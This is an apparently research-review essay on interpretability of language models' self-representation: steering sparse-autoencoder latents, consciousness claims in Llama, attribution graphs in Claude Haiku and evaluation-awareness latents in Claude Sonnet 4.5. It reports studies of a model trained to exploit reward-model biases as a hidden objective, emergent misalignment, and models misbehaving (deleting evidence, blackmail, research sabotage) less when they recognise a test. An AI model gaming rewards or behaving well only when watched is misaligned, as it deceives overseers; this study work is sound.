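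The steered reply no longer mentions an AI or its maker but still offers help, so at least part of the assistant's manner survived. This is consistent with the latent representing an artificial assistant as the speaker. But it may also be that a model pushed away from everything associated with assistants defaults to speaking as a human, because most speakers in its training text are human.

In the same study, Templeton and colleagues also clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, 34M/31164353, to 10× its natural maximum, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. The texts on which this latent fires don't suggest that it has a role in identity. Presumably Claude's description of itself draws on whatever is most active when it answers, and the clamping made the bridge latent overwhelm everything else.

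The Golden Gate Bridge example undermines the inference that a latent is the model's self-model because steering it changes how the model describes itself. As an invented example, if steering a true self-model latent changed the answer to "Who are you?" in 90 per cent of cases, and pushing an unrelated latent equally hard did so in 60 per cent, then observing a change would favour the self-model explanation by only 1.5 to 1. The rate for unrelated latents could be much lower for a push of −2× than for one of 10×. Clamping a few hundred random latents to −2× and asking each time who is speaking would measure that rate.

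The bridge latent inserts its own subject into the answer, as one would expect of a latent for a topic. A self-model latent should change what Claude says about itself but leave its other knowledge intact, including what it knows about other AI systems. One could test this by clamping 1M/80091 and asking Claude who makes ChatGPT and what a language model is. If Claude can no longer answer, the clamp has damaged its knowledge of AI in general. The published example contains only one question and one reply, so it can't show whether the clamp changes only Claude's account of itself or also causes this wider damage.

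Steering is more informative when the truth about the model is known, because readers can check whether it made the model's self-description more accurate. In another of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, though a transformer can't delete something from a conversation it is still reading. When the researchers clamped a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095) to 2× its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it can't forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced an accurate answer.

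### Claims of consciousness in Llama

Nobody can make that check for consciousness, the subject of the best-known steering experiment on self-description. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) first prompted models to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state and keep feeding their output back into their input. The prompt doesn't mention consciousness. Afterwards, seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported some experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. They almost never did so after comparable prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, or with no preparatory prompt, except Claude 4 Opus, which reported experience in every trial without one.

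For the steering experiment, Berg and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's dictionary for it. They chose six latents related to deception and role-play. One has the label "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona", another concerns instructions to keep up a role-play by concealing an artificial nature, and others have labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the self-referential prompt and Llama's continuation, they asked the model, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and requested an honest and direct answer.

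They first steered each latent separately, from −0.6 to +0.6 in Goodfire's units, with ten runs per setting. For all six latents, suppression led to more claims of consciousness and amplification led to fewer. They then steered two to four latents together, choosing a new combination for each trial. The table gives the results of these combined runs and the follow-up checks.

| Test | Latents suppressed | Latents amplified |
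|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness after the self-referential prompt (50 trials each) | 96% | 16% |
| Claims after each of the three control prompts (20 trials each) | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity of replies to toxic requests, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Bias of replies to political requests, from 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Berg and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to test whether the latents affect honesty in general. Suppressing the latents gave more truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

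They argue that if Llama claimed to be conscious only because it was playing along with the user, amplifying the role-play latents should have produced more claims. It produced fewer, which, taken at face value, suggests that the denials, rather than the claims, may be role-play. They don't conclude that Llama is conscious, and they leave open that the claims may be a sophisticated simulation, or an imitation of how people write about themselves that the model doesn't represent as role-play.

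### Are the denials a performance?

The control prompts support this interpretation less well than they seem to. Berg and colleagues use them to argue that suppression doesn't simply switch off trained disclaimers, since no claims appeared without the self-referential prompt. But if Llama's ordinary denials were deceptive, suppressing deception should have turned at least some of them into admissions, and it turned none in 60 control trials. One could reply that there is something to admit only after the self-referential prompt. In that case the ordinary denials are honest, and their scripted wording, which Berg and colleagues cite to support the performance reading, is not evidence of pretence.

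Chat training is an alternative explanation, because developers train many models to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues describe the replies under amplification as a return to the disclaimers typical of such training. They also cite a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that a 52-billion-parameter model consistently agreed with statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness", both before and after fine-tuning. A model trained on human writing will tend to describe itself as humans do. Anything that weakens the trained disclaimer could therefore lead the model to claim consciousness, even if it has no information about its own states.

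*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In open models including Gemma 3 27B, removing the direction that controls refusals increased the models' reports about their own internal states. The paper warns that such methods could produce self-reports that are more convincing but unfaithful.

Berg and colleagues tested whether steering the same latents weakens trained restraint in general, using violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm requests. Most scores stayed near the minimum whether the latents were turned up or down, so suppression is unlikely to disable all trained restraint. It could still weaken one trained habit, since a model could learn to deny consciousness and to refuse violent requests through different directions. Running the experiment on the base model, which never learned to deny consciousness, would help separate the two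 explanations, and Berg and colleagues agree that base models are needed.

The latents' labels are also doubtful. If a latent stands for concealing an artificial nature, amplifying it should make Llama pose as a human and say yes, as a human would. Instead, it more often said no. Some of the amplified replies also talk about deception, which resembles the Golden Gate Bridge result. Llama calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", or calls its words a fabrication. Turning up a latent for the topic of deception while the model discusses its own awareness could lead it to describe that awareness as fake. On this reading, the latents affect what the answer is about, and Llama need not be lying or telling the truth in either condition.

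Results from the unsteered model would make the experiment much easier to interpret. The main figures compare suppression with amplification, and Berg and colleagues don't state how often the unsteered Llama claims to be conscious after the same prompt. If it does so in 90 per cent of trials, suppression has little effect and most of the difference comes from amplification. The TruthfulQA figures also lack an unsteered baseline. If the unsteered model answers 60 per cent of the questions truthfully, both suppression and amplification made it less truthful, though suppression had the smaller effect.

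The experiment also lacks a comparison with unrelated latents. Its random combinations all came from the deception and role-play group, so they don't show what equally strong steering with a latent for cookery or tax law would do. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* used the same Goodfire dictionary and found mixed results, with latents related to deception or testing only slightly better than unrelated ones at recovering abilities that a model had been told to hide.

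The steering result also comes from one model and one dictionary. Llama's reports about itself seem to depend heavily on the prompt. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), a Llama 70B model examined its own processing over hundreds of consecutive steps and invented terms such as "shimmer" and "pulse" to describe it. When the instructions played down the idea of an inner life, several unsteered runs ended with words like "nothing" and "absence".

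### Checking the answers with truth classifiers

Another way to test whether denials are lies is to check whether the activations show that the model treats them as false. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict the true answer to a yes-or-no question from the activation at its last token. The training questions had known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. They also ran these questions with instructions to always say yes or always say no, so that the classifiers would detect the true answer rather than the model's upcoming reply. They added questions about dangerous knowledge that models probably have but learn to deny having.

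The best classifier can detect at least one kind of trained denial. When Qwen3-32B denied knowing about certain methods of fraud and hacking, topics absent from the classifier's training, the classifier put the probability of "yes" close to 1. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. On questions about the models' own sentience, the classifier mostly agreed with their denials.

Kaiser and Enderby then repeated 51 questions after a self-referential prompt similar to the one Berg and colleagues used. The table gives the average probability of "yes" for Llama 3.1 70B, first in the model's own answers and then according to the classifier.

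| Whose experience the question concerns | Model, ordinary prompt | Model, self-referential prompt | Classifier, ordinary prompt | Classifier, self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Language models in general | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Humans | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The self-referential prompt doubled the model's tendency to say yes to questions about itself, while the classifier's output barely changed. Kaiser and Enderby attribute the rise mostly to a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. But Llama's confidence that humans are conscious also fell sharply after the prompt, so part of the change may be a general shift towards the middle on every question. The classifier's output for humans shifted too, which makes its stability for the model itself less reassuring.

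This study uses an earlier Llama and different questions from the steering experiment and changes no latents, so it isn't a replication. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that future work might combine the two approaches. One could suppress the deception latents and read the classifier at the same time. If Llama's answers rose to 96 per cent yes while the classifier stayed near 0.2, suppression would have changed the model's answers without changing its internal representation of what is true.

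### A persona latent that changes conduct

A latent for a persona should affect more of a model's behavior than what it says about itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, tests for these broader effects in GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned the model on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect advice. The model then began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

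The researchers looked for latents that had become more active after this fine-tuning, using a dictionary trained on the base model underlying GPT-4o. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

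This is better evidence than one altered reply to "Who are you?" that a persona latent governs behaviour, because the effect extends to many questions unrelated to identity. It also fits the account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which later training selects among characters that the base model has already learned. But the latent represents a type of character, and GPT-4o could behave like that character without representing itself as one, so the effect doesn't establish that GPT-4o has a self-model.

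A similar test of 1M/80091 in Claude would clamp the latent and use a few hundred ordinary requests. If Claude still refused harmful requests and kept its usual tone, the latent would control little more than what Claude calls itself.

### How dependable steering is

All of these experiments chose latents by what they fire on, then assumed that steering them would have a matching effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that what a latent fires on doesn't in general determine the effect of steering it. For example, suppose natural prompts give a model only the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). In model A, an answer's score equals the first number. In model B, it equals the first number plus five times the second. The second number is zero on every natural prompt, so the two models behave identically there, and no record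 of what fires with which answer can tell them apart. But steering by one unit along (0.6, 0.8) raises the score by 0.6 in A and by 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.6 in B.

A better prediction comes from the model's gradient, ∇F, which gives the rate at which the output F changes as each number in the activation H changes. For an intervention that adds an edit Δ(H), Guo and colleagues calculate

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

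which is the average, over prompts, of the edit's effect if the output changed in a straight line. They tested this on four combinations of model and dictionary by removing single latents. Among removals that had any effect, gradient predictions for individual prompts got its sign right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions based on how latents and answers vary together. The gradient is only a local guide, though, and a clamp to −2× or 10× the maximum goes far beyond the region where a straight line is a safe approximation.

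A latent can be a good indicator of what a model knows about its own limits and still be a poor means of changing its behaviour. This also appears in a case close to the Gemma latents for missing knowledge. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a latent that separates things a model knows from things it doesn't, ranking a known and an unknown case correctly about 81 per cent of the time. Yet steering this latent had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Removing a set of 200 latents did have an effect, well beyond that of removing random sets of the same size, but judging by the title, this apparent success came from induced hallucination.

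The effect of steering a latent may vary with the context. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added one unit of a latent's direction at the last token of many different texts, then measured how closely each change in the output followed that latent's average change. A score of 1 means the changes all lie along the same line, and 0 means they have nothing in common with the average. Groups of latents in GPT-2 Small averaged 0.54 to 0.61. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were only 0.17 to 0.22, even for latents that Duan had predicted would steer cleanly.

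These were small changes tested on encyclopaedia text, and larger ones might have more uniform effects. Still, the figures are a reason to distrust steering results from a single prompt. Changing these latents also changed others, and Duan could partly predict by how much. In Llama, latents predicted to have few side effects disturbed about a quarter fewer later latents, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to have many.

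Dictionary steering has a poor reputation partly because of bad labels. It had done much worse than simple alternatives on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its replies. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels for Gemma 2 9B's latents with topic tags that people had attached to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and tuned the clamping strength for each latent separately.

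Steering with tags from several of the sites worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though a plain instruction in the prompt still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Their result suggests that the deception latents in Llama need labels checked on known cases before anyone uses these latents to judge whether Llama is lying.

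A further difficulty is that Llama 3.3 70B can recover from steering in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers steered models towards topics that conflicted with the user's request. The 70B model sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the request while the steering was still on. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did this. If the same thing happens with questions about consciousness, recovery from steering that had an effect at first could partly explain the absence of claims under the control prompts. Reading the full replies for such reversals, rather than scoring each one as yes or no, would show whether this happened.

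## How assistant latents take part in Claude's computations

Steering can show that a latent affects an answer, but not what activates the latent in an ordinary conversation or how its effect reaches the output. Researchers at Anthropic traced both for several behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. When a user asks Haiku about an unfamiliar person, latents that fire on almost any chat help activate a default "can't answer" response, and a familiar name turns that response off. Another model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and a latent for those flaws fired in all 100 chats the researchers tried.

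### Attribution graphs

An SAE rebuilds an activation but doesn't show how the model computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use a transcoder, which learns to imitate part of the model. Most layers of a transformer have two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. The transcoder's latents read the residual stream x at each layer ℓ and predict the MLPs' outputs y:

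$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

The sum in the second equation means that a latent at layer k contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 22 per cent.

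Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy. For a small 18-layer test model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt they study. They add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error term, and they fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the influence of a source latent s on a target latent t becomes a simple product:

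$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the strength of the source latent and w is the weight of the connection. A latent's total input is the sum of all the influences on it, and the latent fires if this input exceeds a threshold. An attribution graph is the network of these influences for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth, and then group latents with similar roles by hand.

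An attribution graph describes the copy, so it only suggests how the original model works. To test this, the researchers steer the groups of latents in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The default "can't answer" response

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. They then drew the attribution graph for the start of the apology.

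In this graph, latents for sport promote an answer that names a sport, while a competing group of "can't answer" latents promotes the apology. In other texts, the "can't answer" latents fire when an assistant lacks the information to reply or questions the user's premise. They receive direct input from latents that fire broadly on chats, so they seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. More input comes from latents for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default because a general latent for first names helps activate them.

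Mentioning the basketball player Michael Jordan activates latents specific to him. Those activate latents for known people and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic for one "can't answer" latent with a threshold of 1.

| Source of input | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |
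| Unfamiliar name | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Known answer | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | 12 × (−0.5) = −6 |
| Total | 7, so the latent fires | −2, so it stays off |

Graphs normally include only active latents, so a graph for the Jordan question alone would omit the inhibition. Lindsey and colleagues found it by comparing the two questions and examining latents that were active for at least one of them. They also steered several groups of latents on these questions and on two requests to name a paper by a particular researcher.

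| Request | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Known-answer latents up | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Known-answer latents down | Haiku sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Unfamiliar-name latents up | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Known-answer latents up | Haiku makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Known-answer latents strongly down | Haiku eventually refuses |

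These results are more informative than Claude's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, because intervening on the latents has effects in both directions and each change fits their supposed content. However, the third result goes against the prediction. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the latents' natural activity to have interesting effects, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

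### Familiarity or self-knowledge?

When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the unsteered Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the known-answer latents were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

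The known-answer latents may represent "I know the answer", in which case Haiku misrepresented its own knowledge in the Karpathy case. A simpler reading is that they represent "this name is familiar". On that reading, they fired correctly, and the mistake came from treating familiarity as a reason to answer. Lindsey and colleagues find it unclear whether the mechanism involves any deeper awareness than a plausible guess based on the name.

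Similar latents exist in Gemma 2. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some latents fired almost exclusively on one group or the other, across all four subjects. The groups were based on what the model could recall, but recall is correlated with fame, so the grouping can't show which of the two the latents track. The unknown-name latent also fires on "Michael Joordan", which suggests it responds to whether the model recognises the name.

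Ferrando and colleagues took these latents from dictionaries for the base model and used them to steer the chat model. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the smallest Gemma 2 refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. The Haiku graph fits this account. The familiar name matters in both models, while the default refusal depends on the chat format. A graph for Haiku's own base model would test this account better.

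A model can also represent whether a name is familiar without using that signal to refuse. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested chat models from four families on real and invented Polish names. In every family, simple classifiers could distinguish real names from invented ones using the model's activations. The largest models from three families never refused in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma 4 12B did, and it refused more than half the time on real people but only 3 per cent of the time on cities. Its refusals look like learned caution about biographies that uses familiarity, rather than a general check on what the model knows.

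In Gemma 4, Brzezinka could control refusals about athletes by adding or subtracting a single direction for familiarity. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent, and steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented ones from 73 per cent to zero. Adding random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and made the text incoherent. Gemma's refusals without steering were a poor guide to its knowledge. Of the 149 real people and places it answered questions about, it was mostly right on only 13.

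Familiarity is still information about the model itself, in a limited sense, because it depends on what that model has read. Brzezinka found that the correlation between the familiarity score and a name's popularity on Polish Wikipedia was 0.10 for a Mistral base model and 0.28 for a version trained further on Polish text. Similarly, a person who finds a face familiar has information about their own past but isn't necessarily thinking about themselves.

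Researchers could separate the two readings by varying fame and recall independently, using obscure athletes whose sport Haiku reliably gets right and famous researchers whose papers it can't name. If the known-answer latents stayed off for the athletes and came on for the researchers, they would be tracking familiarity. The Karpathy question is only one example of the famous-researcher case.

Familiarity can't be the only signal chat models use to recognise questions they can't answer. The "knowledge boundaries" latent in Gemma 2 fires on a request for the current gold price, which contains no unfamiliar name. Chat models may have several narrow mechanisms for this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the same kind of explanation for its own results on whether models notice a concept that researchers have planted in their activations. Models can also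 have a default answer in that task, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes latents that keep the answer at "No" until other latents suppress them.

Chat training may not always produce a default of refusing like Haiku's. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open chat models on questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. The parts of each model that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. This looks more like answering by default, with a late correction, than refusing by default. The comparison with Haiku is loose, because the study covered whole attention heads and MLPs instead of latents, and its questions weren't about unfamiliar names.

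### A goal tied to the assistant

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training can reinforce the high-scoring ones. Reward models have biases, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this. They trained it on fictional documents about reward-model biases, including an invented Oxford study, and then trained it to act on some of these biases. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases.

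The model later acted on biases it had only read about. For example, the documents described a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. No training example rewarded such verses, but the model wrote more of them as training on other biases continued. Similarly, in Berglund and colleagues' experiments with the chatbot Pangolin, a model adopted behaviour described in documents.

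Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million latents on this model, using the fictional documents but no chats. In ordinary text, one latent fired almost only on passages about the invented study or its biases. When they tested it on 100 short questions and statements, it fired on all of them in the chat format but on only one without it, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other latents that seemed related to the biases fired on 19 to 100 per cent of the chats, and on at most 3 per cent of the same texts without the format.

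In the attribution graphs, these latents received their input mainly from latents for the chat format and for AI. Their effect depended on the topic of the conversation. When the user asked for a poem, they combined with latents for poetry to activate latents for adding something to a finished text. When the user asked about law schools, they combined with latents for law, and the answer ended with advice to call 911 or to vote. The table shows the effect of suppressing the bias latents.

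| Behaviour | Rewarded in training? | Normal model | Bias latents suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing verse about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advice to call 911, after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote, after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

"Vegetables" is a sensible answer, so the suppression didn't simply break the model. For the soup, though, the path through the bias latents was weak, and latents for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, promoted "chocolate" directly and more strongly. Training had apparently also created a habit of recommending chocolate that doesn't depend on any representation of reward models.

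Lindsey and colleagues describe the biases as absorbed into the model's Assistant character, because the bias latents are active whatever the user asks and get their input from latents for the assistant's situation. They think fine-tuning probably created this link because it was the simplest way to make the assistant pursue the goal in every conversation.

The test with and without the chat format shows that the format activates the latents, but a latent for whoever speaks next would pass the same test. Replacing "Assistant:" with "Gardener:", or having the model play a doctor in a chat, would help distinguish such a latent from one for the assistant persona. The input from latents for AI and the effect on several kinds of answer favour the persona reading, but the latents needn't amount to a self-model. The model could connect reward-model biases with the assistant's turn without representing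 that it is itself pursuing them.

The result also shows a weakness in the search for identity latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues' weather question would have filtered out the latent that fired in all 100 chats. Its automatic label would not have helped either, since the web texts that activate it are about a study of reward models. An always-active latent may be more informative about how an assistant behaves than one that fires only on "Who are you?"

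Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for a model's ingrained traits among the latents bound to the chat format. Marks and colleagues had set up a blind exercise in which teams had to find the model's hidden objective. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective and had trained their transcoder on the documents describing it. Their graphs are therefore good evidence of how the objective influenced the answers, but weak evidence that an auditor would have found it this way. A blind search would also turn up every harmless latent that fires on chats, and it could easily miss the bias latent, which fired on only 19 per cent of them.

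### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So the "can't answer" circuit is an example of how Haiku can behave, without an estimate of how often it behaves that way.

Choosing prompts less selectively appears to produce fewer clear results. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) started from 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and had a language model label and rate the graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers reviewed the ten graphs with the best ratings and found two interesting. The two groups had different standards, so this result isn't comparable to the success rate of a quarter, but it gives some idea of how selectively published graphs are chosen.

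Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the mechanism, because the graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name latent reduces attention to the name in later parts of the model, which interferes with the recall of facts about it. If the same happens in Haiku, an unfamiliar name both promotes the apology and interferes with recall of the answer, and the graph for Michael Batkin shows only the first effect.

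The corrected copy can also produce the same output as the original model through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains. Outside researchers can't check the chains in Haiku because the model and its transcoder are proprietary, a limitation that *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) notes for another Haiku case study.

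These gaps matter most when a safety audit finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing would be only modest evidence against a model being dangerous, since their method could well have missed the problem.

### The assistant in role-play and stories

The Haiku graphs don't show what happens to assistant latents when the model takes on another character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) later examined this question in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, an open model. The paper compared the model answering as itself, playing one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story. It measured latents at the template tokens between the turns and at the words "you" and "I", and used steering rather than attribution graphs to find out what each latent does.

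The assistant and the role-played characters shared 30, 44 and 24 latents at layers 9, 17 and 22, while the assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. This fits the idea that a chat model asked to play a doctor is still partly the Assistant pretending to be one. Asking for a story may therefore be a better test of a persona latent than asking for role-play, because the latent should be inactive in the story.

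Strengthening any of four latents at layer 9 made the model step out of its role and comment on how it would play the part. With three of them, this worked even after the character had replied, but only if the steering covered part of a later user message. Danilov and colleagues infer that the model links the assistant to processing a task while it reads the user's turn. In Haiku, too, the latents behind the default refusal respond to the format of a user's request.

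But the two studies probably describe different latents. Danilov and colleagues removed any latent that was about equally active in all their situations, because they were studying how the situations differ. This would exclude a latent like the ones in Haiku that fire on nearly every chat, since a request for a story uses the same template as any other request. Of the latents that remained, only eight at layer 9, five at layer 17 and two at layer 22 make the model behave more like the assistant. None of the seven at layers 17 and 22 was active in the stories, but that is a small sample for a general claim.

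## Latents for being tested, found in audits before release

Evaluation awareness, a model's representation of whether it is being tested, is the clearest candidate for a representation of its own situation. A chat model answers as an assistant in nearly every conversation, so a latent for the assistant persona carries little information about any particular one. Whether the conversation is a test varies, and a model can't get that right by repeating a sentence from its training. Researchers also know the answer because they built the test, whereas nobody can check a model's claim to be conscious. And if a model behaves better when it represents a conversation as a likely test, safety tests will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

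Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Anthropic looked for a representation of being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, describes several latents for fake or artificial content that fired more strongly as training went on. Suppressing some of them led the model to misbehave in tests where it otherwise never did.

### Comparing an early snapshot with the final model

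The researchers compared early and final snapshots of the model from the stage of training that turns a base model into a chat model. Anthropic trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from this stage and checked that the SAE worked about equally well on others. The researchers then ran the same texts through the early and final snapshots and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had grown. This is simpler than training a crosscoder, but it could miss a concept that the model learned only after the snapshot used to train the SAE.

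Most of the texts were scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct. In the "synthetic honeypots", for example, Claude works for a company and gets a chance to delete evidence against itself. The table gives the rank of four latents among the ten that grew most on each set of scenarios. A dash means the latent wasn't in the top ten.

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
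|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content (462980) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text (528235) | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety (909609) | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities (1016802) | – | 7 | – | – |

The first latent fires on false statements and made-up terms and makes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. The second fires on boilerplate and nonsense and promotes "lorem", a word from placeholder text. The third fires on discussions of AI safety and on websites such as LessWrong, where people have written about tests like these for years.

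The honeypot column is the most informative because the researchers measured those activations on the prompts alone. The other columns include Claude's replies, so a latent's activation could rise there only because the final model more often writes that the scenario looks like a test.

The top-ten lists also contain latents for colons in data files, C# code and fragments of words. A latent labelled as sexual role-play grew the most on the financial crimes scenarios. It may respond to role-play in general, which would make its label too narrow. People picked these four latents from a much messier list because their meanings fit.

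The latents hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents, and on random chat questions the largest changes were mostly in latents for the chat format, so the growth was not a general drift. However, the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so Claude may have learned to recognise that particular kind of text.

Anthropic thinks Claude could probably recognise tests near the start of this stage, and that training made the recognition more salient. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, in which Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying evaluations when asked to. If so, this is another case of the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe. Both snapshots come from after pretraining, so comparing them doesn't show what the base model already had.

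Some latents weakened over the same period. On questions asking for Claude's opinions about itself, humans and society, the latent that fell most was one for AI self-reflection (130244). Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to reflect when asked about itself. On the misconduct scenarios, a latent for mystical and often harmful AI personas (18620) fell, which Anthropic reads as a sign of real improvement. A single measure of "self-awareness" would have hidden that a latent close to the "self" latents in Claude 3 Sonnet weakened while latents relevant to being tested strengthened.

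### What happened when researchers suppressed them

Anthropic then steered the model away from fourteen directions, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Ten of the directions were latents: the four above and six others, such as one for living in a simulation or a dream. The researchers computed the other four directions from pairs of short prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

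| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves under suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

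On the honeypots, suppressing any of the fourteen directions made Claude mention a test less often, but misbehaviour rose much less consistently. Suppressing most of them led to either no misbehaviour or a rate of 1 to 5 per cent, and with 100 prompts, 1 per cent is a single response.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents with equal force. This also reduced mentions of a test, though by less, and never produced misbehaviour. The result makes it unlikely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The experiments on Llama's claims of consciousness lacked this comparison. The control is weaker for the four prompt-pair directions, because Anthropic didn't equalise their lengths. Random latents also probably have nothing to do with the scenario, so a stricter control would suppress latents that are active on these prompts for reasons unrelated to testing,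 such as the one for business email, which also grew on the blackmail scenarios.

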